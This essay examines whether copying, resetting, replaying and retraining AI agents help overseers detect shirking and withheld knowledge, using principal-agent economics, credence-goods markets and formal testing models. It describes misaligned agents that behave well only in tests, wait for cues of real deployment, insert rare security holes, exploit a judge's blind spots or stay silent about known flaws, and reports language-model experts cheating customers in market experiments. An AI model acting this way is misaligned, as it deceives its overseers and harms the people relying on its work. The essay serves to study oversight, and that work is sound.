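# Copying, Resetting and Replaying AI Agents: Does It Reveal Wrong Answers or Only Bad Behaviour?

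## Two problems of delegation, and what can be done to an AI agent but not to an employee

When one party hands a task to another, economists call the first party the principal and the second the agent. Homeowners who hire builders, patients who consult doctors and shareholders of companies are all principals. Delegation causes trouble when the two parties want different things, or when the agent has information that the principal lacks. People now also delegate work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. The operators of an AI agent can copy it, wipe its memory, run it again from an earlier moment and alter the system itself, none of which an employer can do to an employee. These powers clearly help an overseer find out what an agent does when it could shirk. People disagree about whether they also help an overseer who cannot tell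 if the work is correct.

### Hidden action and hidden knowledge

Arrow's *The Economics of Agency* (1984) sorts the problems of delegation into two types. The first is hidden action, or moral hazard. The principal cannot see what the agent did, and cannot infer it from the result because luck also affects the result. For example, if a contractor who charges by the day mends a roof while the owner is at work, and the job runs a week over, the owner may not know whether the contractor slacked off or rain delayed the work.

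Paying for results often solves this without monitoring. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) illustrate this in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* with a mine owner who can see what a miner finds but not how hard the miner works. A find is worth either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of the better find from one third to two thirds. On a flat wage (zero, in this stylised case), the miner shirks and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for the better find gives the miner enough reason to work hard and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

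Arrow's second type is hidden knowledge. The principal may see everything the agent does and still not know whether it was the right thing to do, because the agent acted on information the principal does not have. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with the everyday advice to ask a mechanic who replaces a part for the old one. The old part shows that the mechanic changed something, but a customer who cannot judge the wear on it still does not know whether it needed replacing.

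Darby and Karni introduced the term "credence good" for services like this in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Economists now use it in two ways, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter distinguish in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011). Some use it for goods like car repair, where the customer can tell whether the car runs but not whether it got the repair it needed. Others use it for any good whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase. The wider sense suits expert work by AI better, so here a credence good means a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it.

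Many jobs involve both problems. Arrow classified the doctor's case as hidden action because a patient cannot check whether the doctor is being diligent. But the patient also cannot check whether the diagnosis is right, and even a perfectly diligent doctor can get it wrong.

A sincere misdiagnosis does not quite fit the textbook definition of hidden knowledge. Rasmusen (2005), in *Moral Hazard*, defines the agent as the informed player, and Arrow likewise assumes that the agent has observed something the principal has not, but a doctor who is honestly wrong is not hiding anything. It therefore helps to split hidden knowledge into withheld knowledge, where the agent has the relevant fact and does not report it, and unrecognised error, where the agent is wrong and does not know it. Unrecognised error does not require a conflict of interest. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment,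 and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), an agent with exactly the principal's incentives can still act against the principal's wishes by accident, because the two have different information.

Withheld knowledge and unrecognised error can look the same from outside. In an example from *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), a chief executive with no technical training supervises an AI coding agent that proposes to rewrite part of the login software. The agent inspects the code and finds a timing bug that the rewrite will expose. The executive cannot inspect code, so she sees only the failed logins and complaints that follow. If the agent says nothing about the bug, it is withholding knowledge. She would see the same proposal and the same complaints if the agent had missed the bug, which would be an unrecognised error.

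### What an overseer can do to an AI agent

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) observe in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* that one can run several copies of an AI, erase its memory, inspect its code and watch its behaviour in a simulated setting. Four such powers matter for oversight.

Copying an agent means starting a second instance of the same model from the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. A copy has the original's abilities and habits but need not have its memories. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) covers situations in which one copy doesn't know what another has just learned. An overseer can give two copies the same job and compare the results, or have one inspect the other's work. But a copy has the same blind spots as the original, whereas a second engineer hired by a firm has a different education and different blind spots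 from the first.

A reset returns the agent to an earlier state, with no memory of anything since. The overseer can then ask the same question again, and the agent cannot deliberately repeat its first answer because it does not remember it. Human forgetting is hard to predict, but it is clear what an AI agent will and will not remember, according to *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023). Formal models of testing build on this kind of forgetting, since a useful test requires an agent that cannot tell the test from the real task and, as *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) adds, that forgets earlier tests. But a reset does not undo the effects of the agent's actions. If the agent has wired money to a stranger, the money stays gone, which is one reason rollbacks might fail as a tool of oversight, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

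A replay runs the agent again from a saved point, with the same inputs or with one of them changed. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so replaying the same moment fifty times gives a range of behaviour, and no single replay proves what happened in the original run. The overseer can learn more by changing an input. For example, if the agent does a tedious check whenever the overseer announces an inspection and skips it otherwise, the overseer has learned something about why the agent skips it. A manager can't learn this about an employee in the same way, because the employee can't be returned to an earlier moment.

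Retraining changes a model's weights in response to scores given to its behaviour. Most of economics takes an agent's preferences as given, so the principal has to work around them with wages and penalties. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), treats AI as different because developers can modify a system's aims in response to its past behaviour. But retraining is only as good as the scores, which come from a judge, either a person or another system. A judge who cannot tell that a proof is wrong will reward it if it is convincing.

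### When judging is easier than doing

How well a judge can do this depends on the generator–verifier gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a piece of work and judging whether it is correct. The gap is favourable when judging is much easier, as with factorisation. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) explains that recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible. Checking a proposed answer takes a split second, because the checker only has to multiply, so a buyer of factorisations doesn't need to trust the seller.

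Judging a research strategy, by contrast, may be as hard as devising one. To judge a five-year plan for a cancer laboratory, a reviewer needs to know which lines of research are likely to succeed, and that is most of what the planner had to know. Waiting for results is of limited help, because a good plan can fail through bad luck and nobody sees how the rejected plans would have gone.

Preparation can sometimes make a task easier to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the examples of an answer key, which makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of tests, which spares a reviewer from reading a program line by line. But someone has to write the key or the tests first, and that takes knowledge a weak principal may lack.

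Machine-learning researchers use nearly the same phrase for something narrower. Language models often verify outputs more reliably than they generate them, which *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) calls the generation-verification gap. This gap is between two abilities of one system, so it does not show whether a human buyer can judge the work. But it is a reason to think that a copy set to check a piece of work might catch the original's mistakes.

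### One proof and three ways for it to fail

Suppose a firm that makes encryption software commissions an AI agent to write a 100-page proof that a new protocol is secure. Nobody at the firm can follow the mathematics. The agent writes in ordinary mathematical prose, and a lemma on page 60, an intermediate result on which the rest depends, is false. If the agent had written the proof in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step, the firm's staff would only need to make sure that the theorem was the one they wanted. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) recommends this division of labour.

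In case A the agent skips the lemma but reports that it checked it. This is hidden action, and rerunning the agent helps. The firm can go back to the saved state just before page 60, run the agent forward fifty times and count how often it does the check. It can announce an inspection in half of the runs and see whether that changes how often the agent checks. It can also retrain the agent, scoring down every run that claims a check it did not make. The firm needs no mathematics for any of this as long as a missing check is easy to see. If the agent learns to write a page of plausible algebra instead of checking, the firm needs an expert to tell a sham check from a real one, and case A becomes much closer to hidden knowledge.

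In case B the agent does check the lemma, finds it doubtful and stays silent. (An AI system "knows" the lemma is doubtful if its working notes or internal computations register the doubt.) Running the agent again under the same conditions will most likely produce the same silence, so the firm can change the conditions. It can take a fresh copy that has no proof to deliver, tell it that a competitor wrote the manuscript, and ask for the weakest step. If the agent kept quiet because admitting the doubt would have lowered its score, the copy has no such reason and may well point to page 60.

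The copy could also fail. It could share the original's habit of passing over doubts, or, under pressure to find fault, it could call a sound lemma wrong. The firm's staff cannot settle the matter by reading the argument, so their best hope is that the copy produces a specific counterexample, which is sometimes easy to check even when the lemma is not.

In case C the agent checks the lemma in good faith, makes a mistake and approves it. The result of a second run depends on the cause of the mistake. If it was a slip, such as a dropped minus sign, another run will probably not repeat it. The firm can then see from the disagreement that page 60 needs an expert, but not which run is right. If it was a shared error, one that all copies make because they have the same weights and training, even fifty runs will all approve the lemma.

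Some simple arithmetic brings this out. Let *s* be the probability that the model has a misconception that leads every copy to approve this false lemma, and suppose that otherwise each copy approves it independently with probability *p*. The chance that all of *n* copies approve is then

*s* + (1 − *s*)*pⁿ*

If *s* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.2, which are purely illustrative values, a single run approves the false lemma 28 per cent of the time. Five runs all approve it about 10.03 per cent of the time, and more runs cannot bring the figure below 10 per cent. So repetition gets rid of the slips, but the firm cannot tell from fifty approvals how large *s* was to begin with. It could estimate *s* by testing copies on lemmas that mathematicians have already proved or disproved. That estimate would apply only to similar kinds of lemma, and a new protocol may well need new kinds. Retraining has the same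 difficulty, since somebody would have to mark the approval as wrong.

### The claim in dispute

The strong form of the claim is that copying, resetting, replaying and retraining do nothing to solve the problem of hidden knowledge, while the weak form is that they help mainly with hidden action. A single case where they help with hidden knowledge would refute the strong form, and the proof already contains two possible counterexamples, a copy that discloses what it knows in case B and an error in case C that a second run does not repeat. The weak form is harder to test because it is a claim about proportions. It depends on how much hidden knowledge agents withhold and how much they lack, how many errors copies share, and whether anyone can act on what the copies reveal.

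Economists have long studied delegation, but mostly in situations unlike this one. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, on Overcoming Bias, that one prominent account of how humans might lose control to AI did not fit the large literature on agency failures. In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the field in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* and replied that it provides little evidence either way, partly because its models rarely pair a weak principal with a more capable agent. After an extensive search, and after asking several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning is more limited than the agent's, and in one of those either party can be the more limited one. The microeconomist Takuro Yamashita told them that economists certainly could model a limited principal but by and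 large had not, because of the questions they were asking. The vast majority of models assume that the principal understands the environment perfectly, including every action open to the agent.

The finding is negative, and a commenter who praised the review also complained that it does not describe its search method. The review also leaves open how a weak principal would fare, with or without the power to copy. Carlier and Davidson observe that AI agents may face stiffer competition than workers do, because an AI is easy to copy and run, while people can pass on skills only by teaching. That competition would limit agency rents, the surplus an agent can extract because the principal cannot monitor it perfectly. This helps the encryption firm in case A, because agents that bid against each other have less room to be paid for work they skip. It helps little in case C if all the bidders are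 copies with the same misconception about the lemma.

Newer models have only partly filled the gap. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) covers an agent with mistaken beliefs, but the principal knows how the world really works, which is the reverse of the firm's position in case C. The executive and her coding agent are closer to case C, since she cannot assess what the agent has seen. AISI lists as worth studying the case where both parties have limited reasoning ability and the principal's is much weaker. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats an agent's memory and continued identity as things the principal can set by contract, and reports that no earlier contract model for AI had used continued identity in this way.

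## Formal models of testing an agent that cannot tell a test from the real task

The economic model in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) resembles the overseer's situation. In it, a principal does not know whether an AI agent shares her aims. She cannot pay the agent, fine it or restrict what it does at work. She can only test it, wipe its memory after each test and then decide whether to deploy it on the real task.

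If a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with the principal's, knows when it is in a test, testing won't expose it, because it will behave well until the tests are over and then do as it likes. If the tests look exactly like the real task, wiping the agent's memory forces it to act without knowing whether it is in a test.

### How the tests work

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to pay its invoices. The agent can pay the supplier, which is the good action, or send the money to an outside account, which is the bad one. An aligned agent wants what the company wants, and a misaligned agent prefers the bad action. ("Wants" is shorthand here. The model only needs an agent that acts as if it were pursuing these payoffs.)

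| Outcome | Company | Aligned agent | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment, good action | *G* | *G* | −1 |
| Deployment, bad action | −1 | −1 | *R* |
| No deployment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*G* and *R* are positive. The −1 in the last column means a misaligned agent would rather sit idle than do honest work, an assumption Chen and colleagues chose as a worst case.

The company runs *N* tests. The agent can't plan to behave well nine times and steal on the tenth, because it never knows which run it is in. It can only choose a probability *γ* of taking the good action, and the same *γ* applies to every test and to the real task. An aligned agent sets *γ* to 1.

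Suppose the company deploys the agent only if all *N* results are good. A misaligned agent passes with probability *γᴺ*, and once at work it earns *R* − (*R* + 1)*γ* on average. If it always behaves well it passes but then earns −1, and if it never does it fails the first test. The product of the two expressions is largest at

*γ* = [*N*/(*N* + 1)] × [*R*/(*R* + 1)]

The following figures are this reference's own calculations from that formula. With nine tests and *R* = 1, the misaligned agent behaves well in each test 45 per cent of the time and passes all nine about 0.08 per cent of the time. With *R* = 9, it has more to gain from deployment, so it behaves well in each test 81 per cent of the time and passes all nine about 15 per cent of the time.

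Chen and colleagues distinguish a screening effect, in which tests catch misaligned agents, from a disciplining effect, in which tests improve the behaviour of those that slip through. An agent with *R* = 9 that gets past the nine tests still pays four invoices in five correctly. More tests always improve screening, because *γ* cannot rise above *R*/(*R* + 1), the point beyond which the agent would lose by working at all. With 99 tests and *R* = 9, the agent behaves well 89 per cent of the time but passes all the tests only about once in 90,000 attempts.

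Tests work even better when the misaligned agent gets some value from the good action. If the good action were worth 1 to the agent and the bad action 10, nine tests would be enough to make it behave well every time.

### What the memory wipe adds

The company might want to employ a misaligned agent if the agent behaves well often enough. The company gains from any agent whose *γ* is above 1/(*G* + 1), and a misaligned agent will accept a *γ* of up to *R*/(*R* + 1). When *R* is at most 1/*G*, no value of *γ* benefits both the company and a misaligned agent, so the best the company can do is keep misaligned agents out. Its average payoff then approaches (1 − *π*)*G* as the number of tests grows, where *π* is the probability that the agent is misaligned.

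When *R* is larger than 1/*G*, the company can do better by announcing a more lenient rule and sticking to it. Under this rule, it deploys the agent if the share of good test results is above a cutoff slightly below *R*/(*R* + 1). With many tests, a misaligned agent does best to keep its share just above the cutoff. If *G* = 1, *R* = 9 and the chance of misalignment is 50 per cent, perfect screening would give the company 0.5 on average. The lenient rule would give it close to 0.9, because even a misaligned agent would behave well about 90 per cent of the time.

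The lenient rule works only if the company can commit to it. If the company expected even a misaligned agent to be worth employing, it would be tempted to deploy the agent whatever the tests showed. The agent would foresee this and have no reason to behave. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment the company can never do better than perfect screening, which is worth 0.5 in this example.

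A company that cannot wipe the agent's memory could instead draw the number of tests at random and keep it secret. This also works if the company can commit to following the draw, but otherwise the tests become worthless. An agent that can count knows that once it has passed the largest possible number of tests, the next task must be real, and a misaligned agent will then steal. The company knows this too, so it won't deploy an agent at that point unless it was confident enough to deploy it with no tests at all. The same reasoning then applies to the next largest number, and so on down. So in this model, the memory wipe gives the company an advantage over an employer, who can surprise employees but cannot make them forget.

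Chen and colleagues leave out what happens after an agent fails. They note that a misaligned agent may behave worse if it expects the principal to replace it with one that has similar aims. The replacement could easily have similar aims if it is a lightly retrained version of the same model.

### Clues that give a test away

An AI agent may see hints about whether a task is real. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests will still screen out misaligned agents if every hint the agent could see in the real task also appears regularly in tests. To gain anything from deployment, a misaligned agent must misbehave after at least one kind of hint, and that hint will eventually appear in a test.

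It may take many tests, though. Suppose the agent gets a hint about whether each task is real, and the hint is right 90 per cent of the time. With *R* = 1 and nine tests, a misaligned agent does best by behaving well when the hint indicates a test and badly when it indicates the real task. By this reference's calculation, it then passes all nine tests 39 per cent of the time, compared with 0.08 per cent without hints, and goes on to steal in 90 per cent of real tasks. A hundred tests would reduce the pass rate to about 0.1 per cent.

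Hints that appear only in the real task undermine testing more. The invoice agent might sometimes receive a confirmation from a live bank that no test could imitate. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, explain that a misaligned agent may then behave perfectly until it sees such proof. More tests do not help, because the agent never misbehaves in them. In Chen and colleagues' version of this case, perfect screening becomes impossible once the chance of seeing proof in a real task reaches 1/(*R* + 1). That is one in two when *R* = 1 and one in ten when *R* = 9, because an agent with more to gain is more willing to wait. How often AI systems recognise tests has to be measured, because it cannot be derived from the model.

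### When the judge misses bad work

So far the company has always known whether a test went well. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the principal (here the company) cannot tell in advance which action is good, but understands and observes the payoffs once the agent has acted.

They also offer a second reading of the model, in which the right action depends on a fact that only the agent observes. The invoice agent, for example, might be able to tell a genuine invoice from a forged one when the company can't. The memory wipe still helps if the company finds out later, perhaps because the real supplier complains, since it can then score the test. This counts against the strong form of the claim, that these powers do nothing about hidden knowledge. But the test works only if the company eventually learns the truth, which doesn't happen with a credence good, whose quality the buyer can't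 judge even after using it.

Chen and colleagues call the assumption "potentially critical". They give proving an important mathematical conjecture as an example of an easily checked task, but they doubt that anyone could reliably score long-term planning. They also suspect that more valuable tasks may be harder to evaluate. Even a proof is hard to check if it is written in prose that the buyer cannot follow, as the encryption firm's is.

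The model can be extended to a judge who makes mistakes. Suppose the judge misses each bad result with probability *q*, independently of the others. A misaligned agent now passes each test with probability *γ* + (1 − *γ*)*q*, and its best choice of *γ* falls to

[*N*/(*N* + 1)] × [*R*/(*R* + 1)] − *q*/[(1 − *q*)(*N* + 1)]

or to zero if this is negative. The agent has no reason to behave well once *N*(1 − *q*)/*q* is at most (*R* + 1)/*R*. With nine tests and *R* = 1, that happens when the judge misses about 82 per cent of bad results. The table gives this reference's calculations for *R* = 1.

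| Bad results the judge misses | Good behaviour, 9 tests | Passes all 9 | Good behaviour, 100 tests | Passes all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 0.08% | 50% | under 0.001% |
| 50% | 35% | 2.9% | 49% | under 0.001% |
| 90% | 0% | 39% | 41% | 0.2% |
| All | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

More tests can make up for a careless judge. A judge who misses nine bad results in ten will still almost always catch a misaligned agent over a hundred tests, and the agent goes back to behaving well some of the time. But if the judge always misses a certain kind of flaw, no number of tests will reveal it.

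A judge's average error rate can therefore mislead. Suppose two judges each miss half of all flaws in a set of company accounts. The first is tired and overlooks flaws at random. The second is alert but knows no tax law, and half the flaws concern tax. A misaligned agent gets past the tired judge in nine tests about 3 per cent of the time. If it knows that the second judge can't spot tax flaws, it can introduce only those and pass every time.

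Kovařík and colleagues build this possibility into a model of an AI coding assistant. A company tests the assistant 1,000 times for security holes and then uses it 10,000 times. The researchers begin with a naive calculation, which assumes that a misaligned assistant inserts a hole in 1 per cent of tasks, whatever the circumstances. If the company initially put the chance of misalignment at 50 per cent, finding no holes in the 1,000 tests would lower it to less than 1 in 20,000.

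A strategic assistant would insert holes less often. If it cannot recognise tests and gains nothing from honest work, its best strategy is to insert a hole in about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37 per cent chance of passing the tests and, if it passes, leaves about ten holes in the code it writes afterwards. A clean record would reduce the company's suspicion only from 50 per cent to about 27 per cent. The tests still do some good, since ten holes in 10,000 tasks is a low rate.

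Kovařík and colleagues then give the assistant a third option, "pretend", in which it does whatever best serves its own aims without any risk of detection. The company cannot distinguish this from honest work, so a misaligned assistant never works honestly. Kovařík and colleagues do not calculate the resulting harm, which depends on how much damage an assistant can do undetected. But they warn against concluding from the simpler model that a large enough set of tests could make the harm as small as the company likes.

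A judge can also mark good work as bad. If this happens 5 per cent of the time, an aligned agent passes nine tests in a row 63 per cent of the time but a hundred in a row only 0.6 per cent of the time. The company would have to accept a few bad results, which would let a misaligned agent behave badly a few times and still pass.

### Honest mistakes and borrowed answers

The models above describe agents that know which action is good. But an agent can make an error without recognising it, and if the judge cannot see the error either, the agent passes every test.

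An agent that does not know it is wrong has no reason to behave differently when it knows it is in a test, so if the judge can see the error, an ordinary test will reveal it and the memory wipe adds nothing. Kovařík and colleagues make the related point that even when an AI system recognises every test, its successes show that it can do at least that much. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, similarly assume that an agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one.

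A principal who can't judge the real work might still be able to test the agent on problems that somebody else has already solved. The encryption firm could pay a mathematician to collect old proofs, some containing a false lemma, and see whether the agent reports the false ones. The firm can then score the tests without knowing any mathematics. If the agent cannot tell the old proofs from the new one, it has to treat them alike, so an agent that would have kept quiet about page 60 will sometimes keep quiet about a false lemma in an old proof, and the firm will catch it. This is the best case for resets as a remedy for withheld knowledge, because honesty on work the firm can score then extends to work it cannot.

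But the agent must not be able to tell which problems have known answers. A security proof for a protocol that nobody has studied before may look unlike anything in a collection of old proofs. Its novelty would then be a sign that appears only in the real task, like the confirmation from the live bank. An agent that can spot such work can be honest about everything the firm can check and stay silent about the rest. The method is also less useful against honest mistakes, because an error rate measured on familiar lemmas may not hold for new ones.

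### Do other models drop the assumption?

Most related models also assume that somebody can recognise a bad outcome. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* extends the testing game to several kinds of task and several rounds of real work. A self-driving car, for instance, might face tests in the city, on the motorway and off-road. An agent may then behave well in one kind of task to protect its chance of misbehaving in another, so a good record on the motorway would not show that the agent is aligned. But any bad action during a test is still detected and ends the game. The paper also notes that finding the best strategy for a forgetful agent is computationally hard in general, so a real agent might not find the strategy that these models predict.

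Kovarik and colleagues study joint simulation, in which two AI agents watch a simulation of their own encounter before they act. This does not help if the simulated agents see no simulation themselves, because any agent that has watched one then knows that it is real. The researchers therefore let each simulation contain a further simulation, with a small chance each time that the chain stops. An agent can then never be sure that it is the real one, and the situation becomes equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly. Two agents that would betray each other in a single encounter can now sustain cooperation, each refusing to cooperate if it has seen the other cheat. This requires them to recognise cheating, which is easy in the games studied because each agent sees exactly what the other did.

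Forgetting can also help a buyer judge something before paying for it. Arrow described why secrets are hard to sell. The buyer wants to inspect the secret first, but has no need to pay after seeing it. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) shows that the sale can go ahead if the buyer can commit to forgetting the secret unless it buys. An AI agent could do this by running on secure hardware that deletes what the agent has read. For example, a drug company could send an agent to inspect a rival's unpublished formula, and the agent would either buy the formula or forget it. This helps a buyer who lacks information, but the agent must still be able to tell a good formula from a bad one when it reads it.

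*Friend or Foe* (2025) studies how to limit the harm from an AI system that might be misaligned by controlling what the system knows and how much freedom it has, rather than by testing whether it is misaligned. The system knows the true probabilities that matter for a decision, but the designer does not, so the designer asks the system to report them and acts on the report. This approach addresses withheld knowledge without a scored test. It offers less against unrecognised error, because in this setup both the helpful and the hostile system know the truth.

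Bergemann and colleagues go further in dropping the assumption by modelling a weak AI monitor that oversees a stronger agent. The monitor does not observe the state of the world, so it cannot tell which action is right. But it can see the stronger agent's bias, for instance by reading its reasoning, and choose how to reward the agent. They prove that a designer can set up the available rewards so that the stronger agent takes exactly the action the human wants, even if the monitor is also biased. The result relies on the idealised assumptions that rewards cost nothing, the monitor reads the bias correctly, and losses follow a simple mathematical form.

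With losses of the same form, an overseer who knows an agent's bias can correct it without knowing the right answer. Suppose an AI agent sets drug doses and aims 5 mg above the dose *θ* that it believes to be right. If it chooses dose *a*, its payoff is −(*a* − *θ* − 5)². An overseer who knows no medicine can deduct 10 points for every milligram prescribed. The agent now maximises −(*a* − *θ* − 5)² − 10*a*, and its best choice is *a* = *θ*. But if the agent honestly believes that the right dose is 3 mg higher than it is, the patient still gets 3 mg too much.

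## What markets for expert services show about second opinions

A car owner can't give a mechanic the same test a hundred times and wipe his memory after each one, so customers use other ways to deal with experts they cannot check, such as guarantees, limits on what an expert may sell, and second opinions. Economists who study credence goods have worked out when these methods should work, and have tested some of them on people and on language models.

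### Three ways to cheat a customer

Suppose a car won't start. A mechanic who replaces the engine when the car needs only a new wire is overtreating. One who replaces only the wire when the car needs a new engine is undertreating. One who replaces the wire and bills for an engine is overcharging. Overcharging is a hidden action, since the owner would catch it by watching the mechanic work. Watching would not be enough to catch the other two, because they depend on knowledge the mechanic withholds.

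Dulleck and Kerschbamer explain when a dishonest mechanic bills for work he did not do and when he does unnecessary work. If the owner pays only when the car runs but cannot see the repair, the mechanic does the cheap repair whenever it is enough and bills for the expensive one, because fitting an unnecessary engine would only cost him money. If the owner asks to see the old parts, the mechanic can no longer bill for parts he did not replace, so he may start replacing parts that were fine. Similarly, an overseer who uses replays to stop an AI agent from claiming work it did not do could end up with an agent that does the work but recommends too much of it.

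In Darby and Karni's 1973 paper, how an expert is tempted to cheat depends on how busy the expert is. Experts with spare time are tempted to do unnecessary work, while those with customers queuing are tempted to bill for work they haven't done.

Two rules can protect the customer. Under liability, the expert has to fix the problem. Under verifiability, the customer can see which treatment the expert provided and pays the price for that treatment. The customer still doesn't learn which treatment was necessary, but in theory verifiability can be enough to protect them, because they can look at what the expert earns from each treatment.

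*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) gives an example. Half of all customers have a small problem and half have a big one. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and cures only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and cures both. A cure is worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who doesn't see an expert gets 1.6. Four experts compete for four customers, and the theory predicts the following.

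| Rule | Prices | What experts do | Average customer gain | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 for the expensive treatment | Give everyone the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one | 2 | 12 |
| Verifiability | 3 and 7 | Treat honestly | 5 | 24 |
| Liability | 5 for the expensive treatment | Cure everyone and charge for the expensive treatment | 5 | 24 |

At prices of 3 and 7, the expert makes a profit of 1 on either treatment and has no reason to recommend the wrong one. So in theory a customer who knows nothing about engines can get honest advice, provided she knows the expert's costs and the expert tells the truth when lying would gain him nothing.

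Another remedy is to separate diagnosis from treatment, as when doctors prescribe drugs but pharmacies sell them. In Japan many doctors do both, and Dulleck and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Toshiaki Iizuka which found that the profit on each drug influenced what these doctors prescribed, even after he controlled for patients' health. However, Dulleck and colleagues also cite research on coronary artery disease in which combining diagnosis with treatment raised costs but, under some conditions, improved patients' health. An operator of AI agents can easily separate the two jobs by having one copy diagnose and another do the work, without rewarding the first for recommending more work.

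The theory behind all these remedies assumes that the expert knows the right answer. In Erlei's example the diagnosis is free and always correct. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention experts who differ in diagnostic skill or skimp on the diagnosis, but leave both problems out of their model because they are less specific to credence goods. The standard model therefore covers experts who withhold what they know, but not those who are wrong without realising it. Equal profits on both treatments remove a mechanic's reason to lie, but do not stop him from sincerely mistaking a broken engine for a loose wire. Liability would make him pay for that mistake, but only because the owner can tell that the car still won't start.

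### How people behave in these markets

Dulleck and colleagues tested the theory in a laboratory with 936 participants, who played sellers and customers. They ran sixteen versions of the market by switching four features on or off: liability, verifiability, whether customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and whether customers could choose between sellers. In theory, either liability or verifiability should have been enough to make the market efficient. In the experiment, liability made a large difference, while verifiability had at best a small effect and reputation had little influence. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability sellers often gave customers too little treatment, so the market was no more efficient.

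Replaying an AI agent or reading its records shows an overseer what the agent did, which is close to verifiability. Liability requires somebody to recognise a failure, but buyers in the experiment never had to prove one because the rules prevented sellers from undertreating. The results therefore favour the weak form of the claim, that these powers help mainly with hidden action. But verifiability works only at the right prices, and Erlei notes that human experts often set prices that differ from those in the theory. An operator could set an AI agent's rewards directly instead of relying on the agent to choose them.

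Cheating also occurs outside the laboratory. Xu, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Less for More*, cite a field experiment on car repairs by Schneider (2012), which found widespread overtreatment and undertreatment. The researcher in such an experiment must know beforehand what is wrong with the car, which an ordinary customer does not. Giving customers some of that knowledge may not be enough to protect them. According to Erlei, a field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) found that letting customers diagnose their own problem did not improve outcomes, although online ratings did.

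Economists can also detect biased advice without knowing the right answer in any particular case. Several studies found that the ratio of caesarean sections to normal births in the United States responded to the difference in what insurers paid for each. A Swiss study found that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Neither comparison identifies which patients had unnecessary surgery, and the Swiss result could partly reflect other differences between doctors' families and everyone else.

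An overseer can make the same comparison on a single case by replaying an AI agent. The expensive repair would earn a high profit in half of the runs and no profit in the other half. If the agent recommends it far more often when the profit is high, its advice depends on something other than the car. The overseer can see this without knowing anything about engines, so replay can expose withheld knowledge as well as hidden action. But the test works only if the agent doesn't recognise it, and it won't detect an agent that is honestly wrong, because that agent will give the same bad advice whatever the profit.

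Making an expert's reports more truthful does not always benefit the customer. *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (Hu and Lei, 2023) models an expert who runs a test and sometimes has to report the result truthfully because somebody is monitoring him. At other times he can change it. If the expert also sets the prices, more monitoring generally does not help the customer, and once monitoring is frequent enough, his prices leave her with no gain. This matters to a firm that buys advice from an outside AI provider, but less to one that runs its own agent and pays the same whatever the agent reports.

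### Language models as experts and customers

Erlei put language models into the market described above, with people or other models on the other side. When models played both roles without liability, no deal succeeded, because the experts set aggressive prices and the customers did not trust them. The experts consistently intended to cheat. Human customers were also less willing to approach a model than a human expert without liability.

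The exception was models that had seen data from earlier human markets and had to charge for the treatment they gave. They set prices in line with the theory and attracted more customers, but then undertreated those customers on a large scale, so a customer who trusted the prices would have been worse off.

Erlei also let human experts hand their decisions to a model and choose its objective. Most did, and the objectives they chose most often were their own profit and the market's overall efficiency. A human expert can promise to put customers first but can't show them the instructions he is following. When customers could see a model's objective, they chose models set to pursue efficiency, and the market did very well even with neither liability nor verifiability. When customers couldn't see the objective, the gain disappeared.

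Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated the exercise with GPT-5.1, then a leading OpenAI model, as every expert and customer. They ran 50 one-round markets for each set of rules, and for most sets they also ran 15 markets of 16 rounds. In the longer markets, falling prices drew in most of the customers, but the experts kept cheating unless they were instructed to care about others. The customers looked at how high the prices were and not at the profit on each treatment, which could have warned them of cheating. Letting customers recognise individual experts had no consistent effect on welfare.

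The instructions mattered far more than the market rules. Experts told to care about overall efficiency rarely cheated. Experts told to dislike inequality almost never undertreated anyone, but in the longer markets they overtreated more. This counts against the strong form of the claim, because an operator who can change an agent's aims can reduce its abuse of private knowledge. The experiments can't show how well this would work on unrecognised error, because every expert received a free and perfect diagnosis. The payoffs were also stated openly, whereas an agent in a real firm may have aims that its operator didn't choose and doesn't know about.

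### When diagnosis takes effort

A real diagnosis takes work, and the customer often cannot see whether the expert did it. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky (2003) model such a customer, who visits one expert after another. According to the summary of their result in *Monitoring experts* (Azrieli, 2021), the customer sometimes keeps searching until two experts make the same recommendation, and then buys from one of them. This gives the experts a reason to do the work, because a careless diagnosis is unlikely to match anyone else's.

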